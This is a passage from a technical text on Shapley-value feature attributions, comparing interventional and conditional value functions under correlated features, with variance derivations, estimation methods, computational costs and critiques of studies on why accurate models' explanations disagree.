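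Knowing which value function was used also helps a reader more for some versions than for others. A reader who knows that a linear model's attributions are interventional can reproduce them from the weights, the input and the feature means. Reproducing conditional values also requires the full list of features in the explanation and the estimate of how they depend on one another. Causal values require the assumed causal order too.

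## Unstable weights and estimation error when features are correlated

When features are correlated, the data may not determine a linear model's weights precisely, which makes interventional Shapley values uncertain too. Conditional Shapley values are less sensitive to the weights, but computing them requires estimating how the features depend on one another. Supporters of each version can therefore object that the other relies on quantities the data do not fully determine.

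### Equal predictions from different weights

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, each have mean zero and are always equal. The models x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 5x₁ − 3x₂ then make the same prediction for every input that can occur, so no amount of data can show which is right.

| Weights | Output at (1, 1) | Interventional | Conditional | Output at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 |
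| (2, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 4 |
| (5, −3) | 2 | (5, −3) | (1, 1) | 7 |

At (1, 1), the interventional values equal the weights. Under the conditional function, knowing either feature reveals the other, so v({1}), v({2}) and v({1, 2}) are all 2. Each feature's Shapley value is therefore 1, whichever model we use.

### Error in the fitted weights

A similar problem arises when features are nearly equal. Suppose an outcome is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise with variance σ², where both features are standardised and have correlation ρ. We estimate the weights from n rows by least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error. To see how accurate the estimates are, we can rewrite the model as

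w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = ½(w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂)

The variables x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are uncorrelated, with variances 2(1 + ρ) and 2(1 − ρ). The variance of each one's least-squares slope is σ²/n divided by the variance of the variable itself. Writing ŵ for an estimated weight, we get

Var(ŵ₁ + ŵ₂) = 2σ² / (n(1 + ρ))

Var(ŵ₁ − ŵ₂) = 2σ² / (n(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.95, the variances of the estimated sum and difference of the weights are about 1.03σ²/n and 40σ²/n. The data determine the sum well but the difference poorly, because x₁ − x₂ hardly varies. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the second expression as a lower limit for the variance of any unbiased estimate of the difference.

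At the input (1, 1), feature 1's interventional value is ŵ₁, and the two-feature formula gives its conditional value as ŵ₁ + ½ρ(ŵ₂ − ŵ₁). In terms of the sum and the difference, these are

interventional: ½(ŵ₁ + ŵ₂) + ½(ŵ₁ − ŵ₂)

conditional: ½(ŵ₁ + ŵ₂) + ½(1 − ρ)(ŵ₁ − ŵ₂)

The conditional value multiplies the poorly known difference by 1 − ρ, which is only 0.05 here. If we know ρ and the feature means, the variances are

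interventional: σ² / (n(1 − ρ²)) ≈ 10.3σ²/n

conditional: ½[1/(1 + ρ) + 1 − ρ] × σ²/n ≈ 0.28σ²/n

With 100 rows, σ = 1 and true weights of (1, 1), both attributions should be 1. Their standard errors are about 0.32 and 0.05.

The advantage depends on the input. At (1, −1), which almost never occurs when the correlation is 0.95, the conditional value has a variance of about 11σ²/n, slightly more than the interventional value. But averaged over typical inputs, feature 1's conditional value has a variance of (1 − ρ²/2)σ²/n, or about 0.55σ²/n, compared with 10.3σ²/n for the interventional value.

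### When stability helps

Conditional values are stable here partly because they barely depend on the difference between the two weights, which is hard to estimate. If the true weights were (2, 0) instead of (1, 1), the conditional values for the input (1, 1) would be (1.05, 0.95) instead of (1, 1). Someone who wants to know which feature drives the outcome learns little from such similar values.

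Stability is also not an advantage when we want to know what one particular model does. The variances above describe how attributions would change if we collected new data and refitted the model. Once a lender has deployed a model, anyone with access can read its weights exactly. Attributions that are the same for all three models in the table hide the fact that the models respond differently to the input (2, 1).

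Caraker and colleagues distinguish between explaining one model and explaining what a class of models learns. They define three properties for a ranking of features by importance. A ranking is faithful if it matches the model's attributions, stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order. They prove that no ranking has all three properties if training can produce two models that rank some pair in opposite orders. A stable, complete ranking has to choose one order for the pair, so it is not faithful to one of the models.

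This follows almost directly from the definitions, so its practical importance depends on how often such pairs occur. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of them, at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value changed order in more than 10% of the models. This happened in 40 of the 43 datasets with at least 20 features, though these also have more pairs that could change order. The survey looked only at correlated pairs, so it does not show how much more often they change order than uncorrelated pairs do.

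The changes can affect the reason a lender gives for rejecting an applicant. In a simulation with five income features with a correlation of 0.7, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models on 10,000 loan applications. For 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on the model.

How stable the ranking of correlated features is also depends on how much their importance differs. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never changed because age was about three times as important. The least-squares formula gives a similar result. With 100 rows, noise of standard deviation σ = 1 and a correlation of ρ = 0.95, the estimates of true weights 1.1 and 0.9 come out in the wrong order in about 38% of samples, compared with about 6% for weights of 1.5 and 0.5.

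It is less clear how large the difference in importance has to be for boosted trees. For a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differ by 0.2, Caraker and colleagues report a 48% rate of order changes in one table and zero in another.

Switching to conditional values does not make the ranking more reliable. In the two-feature linear model at (1, 1), the conditional values differ by

φ₁ − φ₂ = (1 − ρ)(ŵ₁ − ŵ₂)

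The difference between the conditional values always has the same sign as the difference between the interventional values, so both versions put the features in the wrong order in the same samples. When ρ = 0.95, the conditional difference is 20 times smaller, so a reader can at least see that the features are nearly tied. Caraker and colleagues prove a related result for conditional attributions when two features have equal effects and symmetric causal roles. Their experiment on this used the shap library's interventional mode, and they acknowledge that it is not a definitive test of conditional attributions.

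Their remedy is to average the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and report near-equal features as tied. This removes the randomness of training but not the error from having only one dataset. Least squares has no random seed, so 25 fits to the same data would all give the same weights.

### Estimating the conditional expectation

The most direct way to estimate v(S) under the conditional function is to average the model's outputs over the rows of data that match the input on the features in S. Sundararajan and Najmi show how this fails when data are sparse. If no other row shares any of the input's feature values, as is usual for continuous measurements, the input itself is the only matching row, so v(S) = f(x) for every nonempty S.

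The first feature to join gets the whole difference between f(x) and the average output, and the others get nothing. Each feature is equally likely to join first, so all receive the same attribution, whatever their weights. In the recurring example, f = 3x₁ + x₂ with correlation 0.5 and input (1, 2), this method gives (2.5, 2.5) instead of the true conditional values of (1.75, 3.25).

In Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes data, the attributions differed between features because enough patients shared feature values. Body mass index, for example, had more variable attributions than sex. But Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would make each patient's attributions identical across all features.

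Sundararajan and Najmi tried to reduce this sensitivity by smoothing, which treats two values as a match if they differ by less than some fraction of the feature's standard deviation. They used fractions of 0.1 and 0.2. They found no clear way to choose the right amount of smoothing, and the attributions changed with the amount, noticeably so for one of the blood measurements.

A rough calculation shows why the choice is difficult. Take 442 patients, the size of their dataset, and an input at the mean of several independent normal features. This is how many patients we would expect to match:

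| Known features | Within 0.1 standard deviations | Within 0.2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 70 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

With ten features, most sets would have no matches apart from the input itself. Widening the margin gives more matches, but they resemble the input less.

Other methods fit a model of the dependence, as Aas and colleagues did with normal distributions and copulas. Chen, Covert and colleagues surveyed 24 algorithms in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) and classed all nine that estimate conditional values as biased. They classed the standard algorithm for interventional values of linear models as free of bias and sampling variance, given a background dataset. They add that the error of a conditional estimate is hard to measure because the true conditional expectations are known only in simple cases, such as simulated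 normal data.

If the features really are normal, the error shrinks with more data. In the recurring example, feature 1's conditional value is 3 − 2.5ρ. An estimate of ρ from 100 rows has a standard error of about 0.075, which contributes about 0.19 to the standard error of the attribution, even if we know the model exactly.

If the features are not normal, the error may never disappear. In the earlier example where X₂ = X₁² − 1, a method that assumes normal features would give (0, 3) with any amount of data, instead of the true conditional values of (1.5, 1.5).

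Confidence intervals do not solve this problem. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* derives intervals for a global score of how much each feature helps predict the model's output. In a simulation with 500 rows, the 95% intervals contained the true score in 91% to 96% of repetitions, depending on the feature. But the five features were independent, so the simulation did not test the intervals under the dependence that makes conditional values hard to estimate.

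The paper also proves an upper limit on the error from using the wrong kind of dependence model. The limit depends on how far the best model of that kind is from the true distribution, which an analyst usually does not know. With more data, the interval narrows around the value that the wrong model implies, so it can become less likely to contain the true value.

*shapr* (2025) describes a package that lets users choose among many methods for estimating conditional Shapley values. The package includes, for reference, a method that assumes feature independence, but the paper recommends against using it because it often gives incorrect conditional values on real data.

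### The cost of computing conditional values

Even when we know the distribution, conditional values take much more computation than interventional ones. For normally distributed features, computing the mean of the missing features given the known ones requires inverting a covariance matrix, which takes on the order of n³ steps for n features. An exact calculation does this for every subset, so it takes O(n³2ⁿ) steps in total, and adding one feature roughly doubles that number.

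In their 2020 paper on linear models, Chen and colleagues do the part of this work that is the same for every input only once. They write the attributions as

φ = wT(x − μ)

where w contains the weights, μ the feature means, and T is a set of numbers that depends only on the covariances. The two-feature formula is the simplest case.

Computing T exactly still requires all the subsets. According to SHAP's *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation*, the shap library instead draws random orders of the features, averages their contributions to T, and reuses the result for every input. (The page's final formula leaves out the mean, so it holds only for features centred at zero.) Reusing T saves time, but all the explanations then share the same sampling error, which does not average out when we combine them into a global score.

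Chen and colleagues' simulation with the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ and the input (1, 1, 1) shows how correlation affects the sampling error. If only features 2 and 3 are correlated, the conditional values are

φ₁ = 1, φ₂ = 2 + ρ/2, φ₃ = 3 − ρ/2

Chen and colleagues repeated the estimate 20 times for each number of sampled subsets and found that the estimates converged more slowly as the correlation rose. This happens because a feature's contribution varies more between orders when the correlation is higher. Feature 2 adds 2 + 3ρ if it joins before feature 3 and 2 − 2ρ if it joins after, so its contribution in a random order has a standard deviation of 2.5ρ. To estimate φ₂ with a standard error of 0.1, we need about 6 random orders when ρ = 0.1 but about 500 when ρ = 0.9. With three features it would be easier to go through all six orders, but with dozens of features there are too many to go through.

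Sampling can also make explanations of the same prediction differ from run to run. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), two runs on heart-arrhythmia data with 278 features produced different leading features. The paper also compares conditional and marginal estimates for fixed neural networks on diabetes data, but the estimators had different settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of conditioning.

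For a moderate number of features, faster algorithms have made sampling unnecessary. Aanes (2025), in *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer*, estimates v(S) by a linear regression of the model's predictions on the features in S. All of these regressions use parts of the same matrix, so the method solves them together instead of one at a time. These are the running times of Aanes's exact method and of the shapr package:

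| Data | Features | Subsets | Aanes | shapr, all subsets | shapr, sampled subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 11 | 2,048 | 3.7 seconds | 19 minutes | 17 minutes (used all) |
| Life expectancy | 16 | 65,536 | 1.1 minutes | 131 minutes | 16 minutes (used 2,744) |
| Simulated | 21 | 2,097,152 | 2.2 minutes | not run | 6.5 seconds (used 200) |

Sampling was fastest on the simulated data and still accurate. The correlations there were only 0.2 to 0.3, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that estimates converge quickly when correlation is low. Aanes's computer ran out of memory beyond about 21 features. The method solves every regression without approximation, but it assumes that the expected prediction is a linear function of the known features, so its estimates are biased when that assumption is false.

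### Why accurate models disagree

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, studied how often accurate models give different explanations. The study trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on each of 24 classification datasets, using three random seeds. It then compared each pair of models' SHAP attributions on the test cases that all five models put in the same class, about 68% on average. The comparison used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, and counted a value below 0.5 as substantial disagreement.

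Of the 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% showed substantial disagreement. The average rank correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model determines the explanation.

A second experiment on 20 datasets used the same training data for every model. XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, had an average rank correlation of 0.369 with logistic regression but exactly 1 with copies of itself trained with different seeds. This perfect agreement is weak evidence that retraining has little effect, because XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so changing the seed does not change the model. Caraker and colleagues trained each tree on a random 80% of the rows and features and found that the seed often mattered.

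Thackshanaramana attributes the gap between tree-based and linear models to interactions. A supporting theorem states that the gap persists however much data there is if the true relationship contains an interaction, and disappears if the relationship is additive. The second claim is wrong. If the outcome depends on x₁² + x₂ and x₁ is symmetric around zero, a linear model gives x₁ a weight of about zero, while a tree-based model can learn the curve and give x₁ a large attribution.

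The theorem is also not about correlation. Correlated features need not interact, as the recurring example shows, although Thackshanaramana says that virtually every real dataset with correlated features satisfies the theorem's assumption. Thackshanaramana's proof of the formula for linear models also ignores correlation, because it replaces each conditional mean with an unconditional one.

Correlated features can cause disagreement even without interactions, as with the weights (1, 1) and (2, 0). In the study, different kinds of linear model had average rank correlations of only 0.76 to 0.83 with one another. None of them can represent an interaction, which suggests that something else contributes to the disagreement. Correlated features are probably part of the cause, since the models used different penalties on their weights and so could divide weight differently among those features.

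The results for neural networks support the study's conclusion even less. Their average rank correlation was 0.552 with one another and 0.509 with tree-based models, so comparing across model types lowered agreement only slightly. Thackshanaramana suggests that randomness in training explains the disagreement between networks.

Agreement also fell as the number of features rose. For datasets with more than 50 features, the average rank correlation between tree-based and linear models was 0.287. This result does not show whether correlated features or interactions caused the disagreement, because having more features allows more of both.

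Separating them would require comparing models that give the same scores. The study required only that the models predict the same class, so one model could give a probability of 0.55 and another 0.95. Such models give different outputs on real inputs, so their attributions can differ under either value function, even when the features are independent. As explained earlier, models that give the same score for every input that can occur have the same conditional values. Their interventional values can differ, but only if the features are dependent, because with independent features the artificial inputs could also occur in reality. A future study could therefore match models on their scores and compute both versions. Any disagreement found in the interventional values but not in the conditional ones would be due to dependence.

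Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score for each prediction, the average rank correlation between the attributions of several models that predict the same class. When the score was above 0.7, the explanation matched that of another model in 89.2% of cases, compared with 34.1% when the score was below 0.5. The thresholds come from the same datasets as these results, so they may work less well on other data.

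A high score also does not show that the explanation describes the world correctly. Ridge regression uses only the elastic net's penalty on squared weights, so it also splits the weight equally between two identical features. Several ridge models would therefore agree on the two features' attributions even if only one feature affected the outcome.
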